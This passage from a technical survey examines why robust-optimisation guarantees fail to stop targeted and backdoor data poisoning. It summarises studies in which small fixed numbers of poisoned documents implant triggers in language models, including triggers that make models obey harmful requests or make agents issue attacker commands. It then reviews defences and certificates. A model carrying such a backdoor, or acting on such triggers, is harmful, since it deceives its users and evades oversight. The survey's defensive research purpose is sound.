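An untrained model whose clean gradient has norm 1 already satisfies this guarantee, so an algorithm could meet it by returning its starting weights. The adversary's share would have to fall to 0.04% to lower the tolerance to 0.1 with the same σ.

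In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained the image classifier ResNet101 on ImageNet. Under the standard training schedule, the norm of the training gradient was between roughly 0.2 and 0.6, while the typical distance of an individual gradient from the average was between about 4 and 12. This distance combines the variation in all directions, whereas σ concerns a single direction, so σ could be much smaller.

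Suppose the total is 10 and the adversary controls 1% of the data. The tolerance is then below 0.2 only if σ is below 2, which means each direction must account for less than 4% of the total variance. With 5% corruption, the limit is 0.8%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how the variance is divided among directions. Since real data often have a few directions of large variation, the tolerance could easily exceed every gradient norm in the run.

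The norm of the gradient also depends on how large the weights are. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs so that multiplying the preceding weights by a positive number c leaves the predictions unchanged. This divides the gradient with respect to those weights by c, and their part of the Hessian by c². The local gradient spread is also divided by c, so larger weights don't make a tolerance based on it easier to meet. But if a tolerance uses one σ for a whole region, a poor network can meet it by having large weights.

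### The adversary's choice among minima

Even a tolerance that excludes everything except neighbourhoods of local minima leaves open which minimum training reaches. Tilt the earlier double well slightly, so that one valley is deeper:

F(w) = (w² − 1)²/4 + 0.05w.

The left minimum, near −1.02, has a loss of −0.051, and the right one, near 0.97, has a loss of 0.049. The ridge between them is located at about 0.05. With exact gradients and small steps, descent from any point left of the ridge reaches the left minimum, which has the lower loss.

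Descent now uses an oracle with Δ = 0.1. Between about −0.05 and 0.05, the slope is positive but less than 0.1, so descent would move left with exact gradients. The adversary subtracts 0.1 from the slope, which makes it negative, and descent moves right. Once descent has crossed the ridge, the adversary can return exact gradients, and descent settles at the worse minimum, where the loss is 0.1 higher.

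The second derivative there is 1.85, so the point also meets the second-order guarantee, with both tolerances at zero. It is an exact local minimiser, while Yin and colleagues guarantee only an approximate one. The random perturbations in ByzantinePGD don't help descent leave this point, because they rely on negative curvature and the curvature here is positive.

Only about 3% of the starting points between −1.5 and 1.5 lie in the interval where the adversary can change the outcome for the worse. But the harm can be arbitrarily large, because the adversary only has to control the slope near the ridge. If the left valley were deeper by 100 and the slopes near the ridge stayed the same, the harm from the same push would increase by 100.

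Searching for the global minimum would limit the harm but not remove it. Suppose the tilt is either 0.05w or −0.05w, and Δ = 0.05. The oracle can return w³ − w in both cases, so no algorithm can determine which valley is deeper. Whatever point an algorithm returns, the loss there is at least 0.05 above the minimum for one of the two tilts.

### From the training sample to new data

F is an average over the whole clean distribution, so a bound on F applies to new data. But training uses a finite sample. Boudou and colleagues bound the excess loss on new data by the sum of an optimisation error on the honest sample and a generalisation error. They note that earlier work on robust distributed learning concentrated on the optimisation error.

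For gradients, the link between sample and distribution is uniform convergence. If F_S is the clean-sample objective and

‖∇F_S(w) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ δ for all w,

then any point with a small gradient on the sample has a gradient at most δ longer on F. The difficulty, as with robust gradient estimates, is that the bound has to cover every w at once. At a single w fixed in advance, 1.2 million gradients that typically lie 10 from their mean would give an error of only about 0.009.

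For models with a single nonlinearity, such as nonconvex robust regression, uniform convergence holds once there are more examples than parameters, up to logarithmic factors. *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization* (Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2018) replaces the number of parameters with norm-based measures of a model's capacity. For smooth models, its bounds do not depend on the dimension. According to a reviewer's summary of the paper's argument, a stationary point of the sample objective then has near-optimal loss on new data if F also satisfies gradient dominance, a family of conditions that includes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality.

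Foster and colleagues also show that dimension-free rates are impossible in the worst case for a single ReLU unit, although an extra assumption about the data restores them. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so a slight change in the weights can switch an example's gradient on or off. If the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as inputs, then for any subset of them, some weights turn the unit on for only that subset. The average gradient over that subset may be very different from the average over new data.

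Earlier work matched the critical points of F_S to those of F by assuming that the Hessian of F has no zero eigenvalues at its critical points. Matrix sensing violates this because rotating the solution leaves the loss unchanged. *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk* (Li, Tang and Wakin, 2019) establishes a correspondence without that assumption and applies it to matrix sensing and phase retrieval.

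A lookup table shows what goes wrong when a model has too many parameters for its data. Let there be d equally likely inputs, and let the model store one number w_j as its prediction for input j. The loss is half the squared error. Suppose that the training sample covers 60% of the inputs and the model has learned these exactly, while its other entries are off by 5. The loss and its gradient are both zero on the sample. On new data the loss is

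0.4 × ½ × 5² = 5.

For a table with d entries, the gradient of F has norm 3.2/√d. This is 0.32 for a hundred entries and 0.003 for a million, while the loss is still 5. Even where uniform convergence holds, it can therefore fail to help, because the gradient of F can be tiny while there are large errors on 40% of inputs. The objective here is convex, so these failures do not require bad local minima.

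Modern networks usually have more parameters (d) than training examples (n). ResNet18, for example, has about 11 million parameters, while the CIFAR-10 image dataset has 50,000 training examples. A uniform bound of order σ√(d/n) is then about 15σ, which is too large to be informative. Extending the robust guarantees to F requires the same kind of uniform bound, so for such a network the standard proofs can support at most a statement about the clean-sample objective.

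### Low loss and few mistakes

In classification, the goal is a low error rate, but training minimises a smooth substitute, commonly the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Every mistake has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so the error rate is at most F/0.69, where F is the average clean loss. A clean loss of 0.007 therefore guarantees an error rate of at most about 1%, but a loss of 0.1 allows up to about 14%.

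At moderate loss values, a model with lower loss can have higher error. A model that classifies every example correctly with a margin of 0.1 has a loss of 0.64, while one that classifies 90% of examples correctly with a margin of 5 and the rest incorrectly with a margin of −1 has a loss of 0.14. A bound on how far the loss exceeds its minimum is even less informative about error if the labels are noisy, because the minimum itself may be well above zero.

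### Perfect training scores with poor test scores

The lookup table had unlearned entries because its training sample didn't cover them. Real networks may have similarly bad solutions that SGD can reach. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) tested this by choosing the starting weights adversarially. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorised these labels, then continued training it on the original images with correct labels.

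The table shows the test accuracy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. In every case the network reached at least 99.99% accuracy on the correctly labelled training images.

| Training on correct labels | Random start | Start from memorised random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
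| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Data augmentation here means training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images. With plain SGD, changing the starting point lowered test accuracy by 29 percentage points but did not lower training accuracy. Across the four architectures and four datasets in the study, test accuracy fell by as much as 40 points.

How far the weights moved suggests why. From the bad start, plain SGD moved the weights by about 21% of their final norm, compared with 95% from a random start. It changed the memorising network only enough to fit the correct labels. With all three additions, the distance rose to more than twelve times the final norm, and the effect of the bad start disappeared.

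All the labels in the final phase were correct, so SGD was minimising the clean-sample objective itself. A network that fits every example with high confidence has a loss and a gradient close to zero, and Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient norm falls to zero on CIFAR-10. A guarantee about this objective, even a guarantee of reaching its global minimum, could not distinguish the network with 85% test accuracy from the one with 56%.

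Unlike the strong contamination adversary in the theory, the adversary in this experiment has complete control over the starting weights but no influence once training on the correct labels begins. The experiment therefore shows that SGD can reach bad solutions, but not that an adversary controlling 1% of the data could lead a network to one.

### Good networks that are not at stationary points

On larger tasks, useful networks often fail the small-gradient criterion. In the ResNet101 runs of Zhang and colleagues, the training loss levelled off within each stage of the schedule, but the gradient norm stayed roughly constant. When they held the learning rate (the step size) at 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 throughout a run, smaller steps led to larger gradients. Extending one run from 90 to 300 epochs (passes through the data) did not reduce the gradient either. The same pattern appeared with Transformer-XL,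 a language model, on Wikipedia text. Zhang and colleagues estimated each gradient from a very large batch, such as 160,000 images, because small batches make the norm look larger than it is.

Their explanation is that the weights keep moving while the average loss stays constant. They illustrate this with the function

100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂.

Gradient descent provably converges to a stationary point if the step size is below 0.02. With a step size of 0.04, the parameters cycle among a few points. The loss averaged over the cycle converges, but the average gradient norm cannot be zero, because the parameters would stop moving if it were. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average change in loss per step goes to zero for a class of networks, but their theorem does not bound the loss.

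Chaudhari and Soatto had already argued in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles for deep networks* that the most likely paths of SGD resemble closed loops. Generalisation theory has begun to account for such paths. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) extends stability analysis to weights that oscillate indefinitely, relying on the observation that statistics of the learned function can settle even when the weights do not.

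Gradients can also grow during training. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) trained a 120-million-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens (word fragments), and the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end.

Defazio traces the late rise to weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. In a layer followed by normalisation, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so each gradient step lengthens them. The two effects balance when

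‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2λ/η),

where g is the gradient, λ the strength of weight decay and η the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter doubles this ratio. As the schedule lowers η towards zero, the weights shrink and the gradient grows. Making weight decay fall along with the learning rate largely removed the increase and also gave a lower loss.

Defazio's finding is weaker evidence against stationarity than the ImageNet runs because it concerns small-batch gradients, which are mostly noise. It does confirm that the gradient norm can change for reasons unrelated to model quality. Together with the bad minima on CIFAR-10, these results show that a small gradient is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good network. An algorithm that stops only when the gradient is small, such as ByzantinePGD, may also need far smaller steps than practitioners use.

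### Does the success of ordinary training survive an adversary?

One could reasonably reply that dead networks and random-label starts are contrived, whereas ordinary training usually works. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas observe that SGD runs from different random starts tend to generalise equally well. In their experiments, standard training recovered even from a terrible start. If the stationary points that training finds are good, keeping the gradients close to the clean ones might be enough in practice.

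Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, provide a way to test part of this reply. They track the weights w_t during training and compute

Σ_t ∇F(w_t)·(w_t − w*) / Σ_t (F(w_t) − F(w*)),

where w* is the final point of an earlier run. If this ratio is at least some positive K, the average excess loss over w* is at most 1/K times the average of ‖∇F(w_t)‖ · ‖w_t − w*‖. Small gradients along the path then do imply a loss not far above that of a typical trained network, provided that the path stays close enough to w*. The ratio stayed above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 for the language model BERT. For GPT-2, another language model, it was negative, and ImageNet showed a similar lack of convexity. The reply therefore has some support on the first two tasks, but not on the other two.

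These runs had no adversary, and their regularity may depend on that. It is a fact about the random starts and random batches of ordinary training, whereas an adversary selects its errors. We can compare clean descent with descent that uses a Δ-inexact oracle from the same starting point. If F is β-smooth, the distance e_t between the two runs satisfies

e_(t+1) ≤ (1 + ηβ)e_t + ηΔ.

With η = 0.01, β = 1 and Δ = 0.01, this allows a distance of about 210 after a thousand steps. If F were convex, the distance would be at most ηΔ times the number of steps, or 0.1. The distance of 210 is a worst case, since errors grow only where the loss curves downward and shrink where it curves upward. But if the path crosses a few ridges early in training, an adversary has several chances to choose which valley it enters.

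Flat valleys give the adversary another opportunity. In a lookup table with 1,000 entries, suppose that the entries missing from the sample happen to start at the right values. The clean-sample gradient is zero for these entries, so an oracle with Δ = 0.1 can push them in the same direction at every step. After 1,000 steps of size 1, they have moved a distance of 100, and the loss on new data has risen by

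100²/(2 × 1,000) = 5.

The loss on the sample and its gradient are still exactly zero. A penalty that pulls these entries back with strength 0.01 per unit of distance stops the drift at Δ/0.01 = 10, which limits the increase to 0.05. Regularisation therefore probably matters under attack, as it did for the bad starting weights, but the guarantees for robust gradient estimation cover it only if the penalty is part of the objective.

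Direct tests with a persistent adversary are less reassuring than the recovery experiment. When Malinovsky and colleagues let attackers query the robust aggregation rule, a model that had trained well without an attack lost more than half its accuracy. The honest workers in that test had very different data, which makes robust aggregation harder, so other settings may do better.

Anyone who needs the average error rate can measure it on clean examples collected after training. With 10,000 of them, the measured rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. If an adversary replaces 1% of these test examples, the measured rate changes by at most one further percentage point, because each example counts as either right or wrong. This bound holds without assumptions about smoothness, the gradient spread or the number of parameters, but only if the adversary could not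 see the test examples when planting the training data. Otherwise, the planted data could make the network do well on exactly those examples.

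## Why guarantees on average loss miss targeted and backdoor attacks

A clean test set measures an average error rate, and a bound on the clean objective F also concerns an average. Many attackers can get what they want without changing either one noticeably. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, distinguish indiscriminate from targeted poisoning, and Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, treat backdoors as a related but separate threat. The three aims are as follows:

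- An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy on test data in general.
- A targeted attack changes the predictions on a few inputs chosen in advance, such as one particular photograph. The attacker does not alter those inputs.
- A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. After deployment, the attacker can add the trigger to any input.

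A bound on F, the average clean loss, protects only against indiscriminate attacks. A proof that F is close to its minimum rules out poisoning that raises F by a large amount. For a general nonconvex loss, even this protection is incomplete, because the proof then bounds only the gradient of F, not F itself.

### What a targeted attack costs on average

Suppose an attack targets a region of inputs that has probability p under the clean distribution. If the attack raises the loss there by at most M and changes nothing elsewhere, the average loss rises by at most pM. For p = 10⁻⁶ and M = 10, this bound is 0.00001. But a logistic loss of 10 across the region means the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.00005, so it is confidently wrong on the whole region.

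A rare region also has little effect on the clean gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a region of probability p contributes at most about σ√p in any direction, which is 0.001 for σ = 1 and p = 10⁻⁶. With 1% corruption, the error floor σ√ε is 0.1, a hundred times larger.

A bound on F protects the target only if it is extremely tight. Every mistake has a logistic loss of at least 0.69, so if the loss is the same throughout the region, the bound rules out mistakes there only when it is below 0.69p, which is 7 × 10⁻⁷. The lower limit of εσ²/8 for strongly convex losses is 0.00125 at 1% corruption and σ = 1, about 1,800 times that threshold.

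Testing is also unlikely to detect these attacks. A random test set of 10,000 clean examples has a 1% chance of including at least one input from the region. If the target is one photograph, p is practically zero.

### A backdoor in an unused coordinate

With a backdoor, the change in F can be exactly zero. Take a linear model that predicts u·x + wz, where the vector x holds the ordinary inputs and z is one extra coordinate, and let the loss be half the squared error. On all clean data z = 0. The gradient of a clean example's loss with respect to w is then

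(u·x + wz − y)z = 0,

so F does not depend on w. As long as u has its best value, every w gives a global minimum of F, with zero gradient and no negative curvature. But the prediction on an input with z = 1 is u·x + w. If w = 10, anyone who can set z to 1 can add 10 to any prediction.

An attacker can set w by planting examples with x = 0, z = 1 and y = 10. Least squares then returns w = 10, even with only one planted example, because no clean example constrains w. The attack does not change the value of u.

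By the time Sever checks the gradients, the model fits the planted examples perfectly, so their gradients are zero and Sever has no basis for removing them. Its guarantee still holds, because the clean gradient is as small as it would be after training on clean data alone.

A filter that runs at every step is more likely to catch the attack, because each planted gradient has length 10 when training starts at w = 0. But as in the hilltop example, these gradients make up 1% of the sample and add only about 1 to the variance, which a filter set for σ = 1 can tolerate. To catch them, whoever sets the filter would have to know that clean gradients never vary in this direction.

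The failure occurs because F contains no information about inputs that the clean distribution never produces. Local minima and saddle points do not cause it, since the loss in this example is convex.

Overparameterisation makes such freedom common. To first order, keeping a network's outputs fixed on the training examples puts one linear constraint on small weight changes for each output on each example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with ten outputs each, which gives 500,000 constraints, while ResNet18 has 11 million weights. At least 10.5 million independent directions therefore leave the training predictions unchanged, even if the network uses every input coordinate. Some of these directions also change predictions on new clean images, which a test would reveal, so an attacker needs one that changes predictions only on inputs with the trigger.

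### Whether weight decay closes the gap

One natural reply is that practitioners penalise large weights, which removes the freedom in w. Adding (λ/2)w² to the objective does make w = 0 the only clean minimiser, and the clean gradient with respect to w becomes λw. A robust method that reaches a clean gradient of σ√ε therefore guarantees

|w| ≤ σ√ε/λ.

For σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and λ = 10⁻⁴, the right-hand side is 1,000.

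The adversary can reach this limit by setting x = 0, z = 1 and y = 1,010 in 1% of the examples. Training stops at w = 1,000, where the pull of the planted examples, 0.01 × (1,010 − w), equals the pull of the penalty, 0.0001w. Each planted gradient then has length 10, and together they again add about 1 to the variance, so Sever accepts the result if its threshold is at least 1.

Guaranteeing |w| ≤ 0.1 would require λ = 1. If the same penalty applied to all weights, it would also shrink the useful ones. It would halve the best weight for an input coordinate that has mean zero and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. Penalising only w would avoid this, but the defender would have to know which direction the attacker will use.

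### Spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) turn the idea behind the unused coordinate into a general condition for binary classification. In their setting, some classifier h* in the learner's model class labels all clean data correctly. The attacker takes examples with one label, adds a trigger that does not change their true label, gives them the other label and puts them in the training set. The learner then picks any model in its model class that makes no errors on the combined data.

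Manoj and Blum's central quantity is memorisation capacity, the number of irrelevant facts that a model can store on top of h*. It is the largest k for which there are k disjoint sets of inputs such that, however we label the sets, some model in the class gives every set its assigned label and still agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1. Manoj and Blum count only the sets that the attacker's triggers can produce. They prove that a backdoor attack is possible in their setting if and only if this capacity is at least 1.

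If the clean data lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s. The attacker does not need to know the subspace. If every clean input is at least a distance γ from the boundary between the classes, a random direction works as a trigger with probability at least 1 − δ once d is of order s·log(s/δ)/γ². For s = 10, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the required d is about 280 with the constant set to 1.

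Capacity can also be zero, as Manoj and Blum show for classifiers that divide space by a plane through the origin, when the clean data spread over a whole convex region. Any change to such a classifier then causes errors on clean data with positive probability. This rules out backdoors that cause no errors on clean data, but targeted attacks may still cause very few. If the data are uniform on a disc, turning a dividing line through its centre by 0.01 radians changes the labels of only 0.3% of inputs, and those may be the attacker's targets.

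The theory also says how many planted examples are enough. The number is of order

(V + log(1/δ))/a,

where V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the model class is, and a is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail. The number of clean examples does not appear. With V = 1,000, a = 0.1 and the constant set to 1, about 10,000 planted examples are enough for a clean dataset of any size. In a dataset of a billion examples, they make up 0.001%.

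The proof relies on a learner that fits every training example, including the planted ones. The theorem shows that the model class can represent the backdoor, and a bound on F does not change this. It does not show that every robust method will fail, because robust training is designed to avoid fitting every example.

### Rare inputs in federated learning

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studies backdoors in federated learning that use rare but naturally occurring inputs. It defines a set of examples as p-edge-case if each input in it has probability at most p under the clean distribution, for a small positive p. The definition excludes p = 0 because inputs that never occur naturally are easier to detect.

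Their main theorem derives backdoors from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a trained network misclassifies. Suppose that a slight alteration to each rare input would make the network give it the label the attacker wants. The attacker can then change the weights of one layer so that the network gives each original rare input the output it previously gave the altered one, while its outputs on the clean examples stay the same. If there are m rare inputs and the alterations have length at most r, the weights need to change by at most r√m/ρ, where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's activations.

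The theorem requires ρ to be positive, which is a strong condition because the layer must then have at least as many units as there are clean and rare examples combined. For CIFAR-10, that means more than 50,000 units. So the theorem, too, depends on spare capacity, and on more of it than ordinary fully connected layers have.

Wang and colleagues also argue that backdoors are hard to find after training. Checking whether a ReLU network equals a given function on every input is NP-hard, and the two can differ on only a tiny set of inputs. For example, suppose an input consists of n independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a hidden unit switches on only if their average exceeds ¾. This happens with probability at most e^(−n/8), which is below 10⁻⁵⁰ for n = 1,000. On all other inputs the unit's output and gradient are zero, so a search that follows gradients from typical inputs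 doesn't find the ones that switch it on. The published proof sketch uses a threshold of ½, which half of all inputs exceed, but the argument works with ¾.

In simulations, the attacks succeeded on image, handwriting and text tasks when 0.5% to 1% of users were adversarial. In the CIFAR-10 test, the final model classified one airline's planes as trucks. Attackers who could send arbitrary model updates, and who tuned the length of those updates carefully, got past norm clipping, a geometric median and Krum, a rule that picks the update closest to the others. Krum sometimes strengthened the attack by discarding honest updates and keeping the malicious one. Attackers who could only change their own data got past clipping and the geometric median, but Krum stopped them on CIFAR-10.

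These results do not contradict the proofs for robust aggregators, which allow a small error in estimating the average honest update. That error is enough for the attack to work when honest updates contain almost no information about the rare inputs. The attack weakened when honest users also held correctly labelled examples of the same kind, but it stayed fairly strong when they held half of those examples.

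### Poisoned images and documents

Early targeted attacks on deep networks mostly worked when the victim fine-tuned an existing model. Geiping and colleagues showed that such attacks could also succeed against networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. The poisoned images kept their correct labels and looked almost unchanged to people. When 0.05% of the training set was poisoned, roughly 600 images, a ResNet-18 network gave the target photograph the attacker's label 80% of the time. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark with 1% poisoning, the attack succeeded against ResNet-18 in 45 of 100 trials, while four earlier attacks succeeded in none. The poisoned images were spread out like clean ones in the network's internal representation, so outlier filters did little better than guessing.

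In the theory behind the attack, training converges to a stationary point of the attacker's loss if the training gradient stays aligned with the gradient of that loss and the steps are short enough. Reaching a stationary point doesn't ensure that the attack succeeds, just as a small clean gradient doesn't ensure a good model, so the evidence for the threat comes from the attack's success rates.

Language models train on far more data, and a fixed percentage of it soon becomes more text than an attacker could plausibly supply. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more clean text. The backdoor they tested made a model produce gibberish after a trigger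 phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant it, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The models still behaved normally without the trigger. In a separate test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

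Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for agents that operate a computer by issuing text commands. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then put the models through three stages of clean training. The table shows the share of prompts for which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

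| Model size | Trigger found in ordinary requests | Rare trigger inserted into the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Average performance did not reveal the poisoning. On general benchmarks, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters scored 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. On a test set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command.

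The ordinary trigger was part of the user's own request, while the rare one was in text appended to an unrelated task, so the two columns do not isolate the effect of the trigger's rarity. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the results also do not test whether a constant number of poisoned documents is enough. They do suggest that 250 poisoned documents are not enough in every setting. With the rare trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, down from 20.0% at the full poisoning rate in a comparable run. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run.

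An attacker also has to get enough documents into the training data, and developers filter web pages before training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) develops a method to estimate how much planted text survives crawling and filtering. It identifies public discussion sections on other people's web pages as a feasible place to plant text.

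### What a fixed count does to bounds in ε

If an attacker plants k examples among n, then ε = k/n, which shrinks as the dataset grows. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest. For a fixed σ, the floor σ√ε would fall by a factor of almost 5, so the guarantee gets stronger with scale while the backdoor works as well as before. If the count alone decides whether an attack succeeds, then no fixed bound on ε, however small, makes training safe at every scale.

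The unused coordinate shows how this can happen. Let stochastic gradient descent go through the data once, one example at a time, with step size η. Clean examples leave w unchanged, and each planted example with y = 10 moves it by η(10 − w). After k planted examples,

w = 10(1 − (1 − η)ᵏ),

however many clean examples came in between. With η = 0.01, w is 6.3 after 100 planted examples and 9.9 after 500, in a dataset of a thousand or a trillion. Real networks share weights between different inputs, so later clean examples can partly undo the change, as they did when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text.

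It also helps to look at the corrupted share among relevant examples only. If the target region has probability p, about pn clean examples fall in it, and the planted share there is

k/(k + pn).

With k = 250, p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 1 billion, the adversary's examples make up 0.000025% of the whole dataset but 20% of the examples in the region. For a trigger that never occurs in clean data, p = 0 and the adversary wrote every example in the region, whatever the value of n, so no estimator can learn the right answer from those examples.

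This calculation suggests that a constant number of poisoned examples should no longer be enough once the clean data contain many harmless examples with the same trigger. Wang and colleagues found that attacks were weaker when honest users held correctly labelled rare inputs, which is consistent with this prediction, although their experiments did not vary the size of the dataset.

### Defences that did help

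Robust training can still help against these attacks. Hong and colleagues found that poisoned examples often have longer gradients than clean ones, and that their gradients point in different directions. They tested DP-SGD, a differentially private training method that limits the length of each example's gradient before adding noise. It stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned example, and it forced attackers who used several to plant more. It also halved the damage from random label changes, but did little against a stronger indiscriminate attack that they consider unrealistic. These benefits appeared even when there was too little noise for meaningful privacy.

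The linear example shows why limiting gradients increases the number of planted examples an attacker needs without removing the backdoor. With η = 0.01 and no limit, about 230 planted examples bring w from 0 to 9. If each gradient can have length at most 1, each planted example moves w by at most 0.01, so the attacker needs 900, which is about four times as many but still a fixed number.

This defence works less well against stronger attacks. Geiping and colleagues also tried differentially private training on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, and had to give up more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on clean data to push their attack's success rate below 15%. Hong and colleagues got favourable results against an older targeted attack, of a kind that loses much of its power against networks trained from scratch. Their results may therefore be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to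 the strength of the defence.

Filtering can also exclude honest users. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled photographs of the targeted airline's planes to ten honest users, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. In another test, Krum kept a backdoor out but also rejected an honest user with 588 photographs of a different airline, and the final model did poorly on those planes. A rule that compares updates only with one another cannot easily distinguish an honest user with unusual data from an attacker.

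Manoj and Blum instead analyse a change to the objective. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the highest loss that any allowed trigger could cause. In the linear model with triggers |z| ≤ 1, this is

½(|u·x − y| + |w|)².

Its average over clean data now depends on w, and wherever w ≠ 0, the slope with respect to w is at least |w| in size. A robust method that reduces the size of this objective's gradient on clean data to 0.1 therefore guarantees |w| ≤ 0.1, whereas the bound under weight decay is 1,000.

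For classification, Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, such training either produces a model that resists the triggers or reveals that the dataset is corrupted. In their trials on handwritten digits, the worst-case training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples, and models with a low worst-case loss also resisted triggers on test images. The proof assumes that the learner can minimise this loss, which may be intractable, and knows every trigger the attacker might use. For a language model, those triggers would have to include ordinary phrases as well as strange strings.

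## Guarantees that cover individual predictions

A pointwise certificate is a guarantee about a single input, which a bound on average loss cannot protect. Let A be a deterministic training algorithm, S the dataset it receives and A(S)(x) the trained model's prediction on input x. A certificate of radius r for x is a proof that

A(S′)(x) = A(S)(x) for every dataset S′ within r changes of S.

If the adversary made at most r changes, the clean dataset is one of these S′, so training on it would have produced the same prediction, even if the adversary aimed every change at x.

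A stationarity guarantee bounds a gradient averaged over the clean distribution, whereas a certificate applies to one input and the given dataset. The certificate compares the predictions the same algorithm would make for that input after training on nearby datasets. It needs no assumption about the distribution or the smoothness of the loss.

However, a certified prediction can be wrong. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) give the example of a learner that ignores its data and labels every input negative. No amount of poisoning changes its predictions, so it can certify all of them, including its mistakes on positive inputs. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

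### Voting over disjoint parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* by Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced a simple way to obtain certificates for deep networks:

1. Use a hash function to assign each training example to one of k parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so changes to other examples cannot move it.
2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of examples.
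3. For a new input, let each model vote for a class and return the class with the most votes. Ties go to the class with the smaller index.

Inserting or deleting an example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. A vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. If N_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, the certified radius is

r = ⌊(N_c − max(N_c′ + 1[c′ < c]))/2⌋,

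where the maximum is over the other classes c′, and 1[c′ < c] is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise.

Suppose k = 100 and the vote is 70 to 30. Twenty changes could make the vote 50 to 50, so the radius is 20 if the winning class also wins ties, and ⌊(70 − 31)/2⌋ = 19 otherwise. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, which may affect two parts. A radius of 20 therefore covers ten replacements, and a radius of 19 covers nine.

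The true radius may be larger than the certified one, because a poisoned model may still cast the same vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses "exact" only for certificates that give the true radius instead of a lower bound.

The guarantee holds for nonconvex objectives because its proof does not analyze the training process. A model that stops at a saddle point or a bad local minimum may vote wrongly, but it still has only one vote. The proof does require a limit on how many parts of the training data each change can affect. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to graphs, where examples are not independent, by assigning each edge or label to exactly one part. Similarly, a developer could assign all pages from a website to the same part, so that a compromised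 site would affect only one model, however many pages it contained.

### The cost in accuracy and in tolerated poisons

Each model sees only 1/k of the data, which lowers its accuracy. But the radius cannot exceed k/2, so a large radius requires many models. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi for CIFAR-10, handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

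| Dataset | Models | Examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
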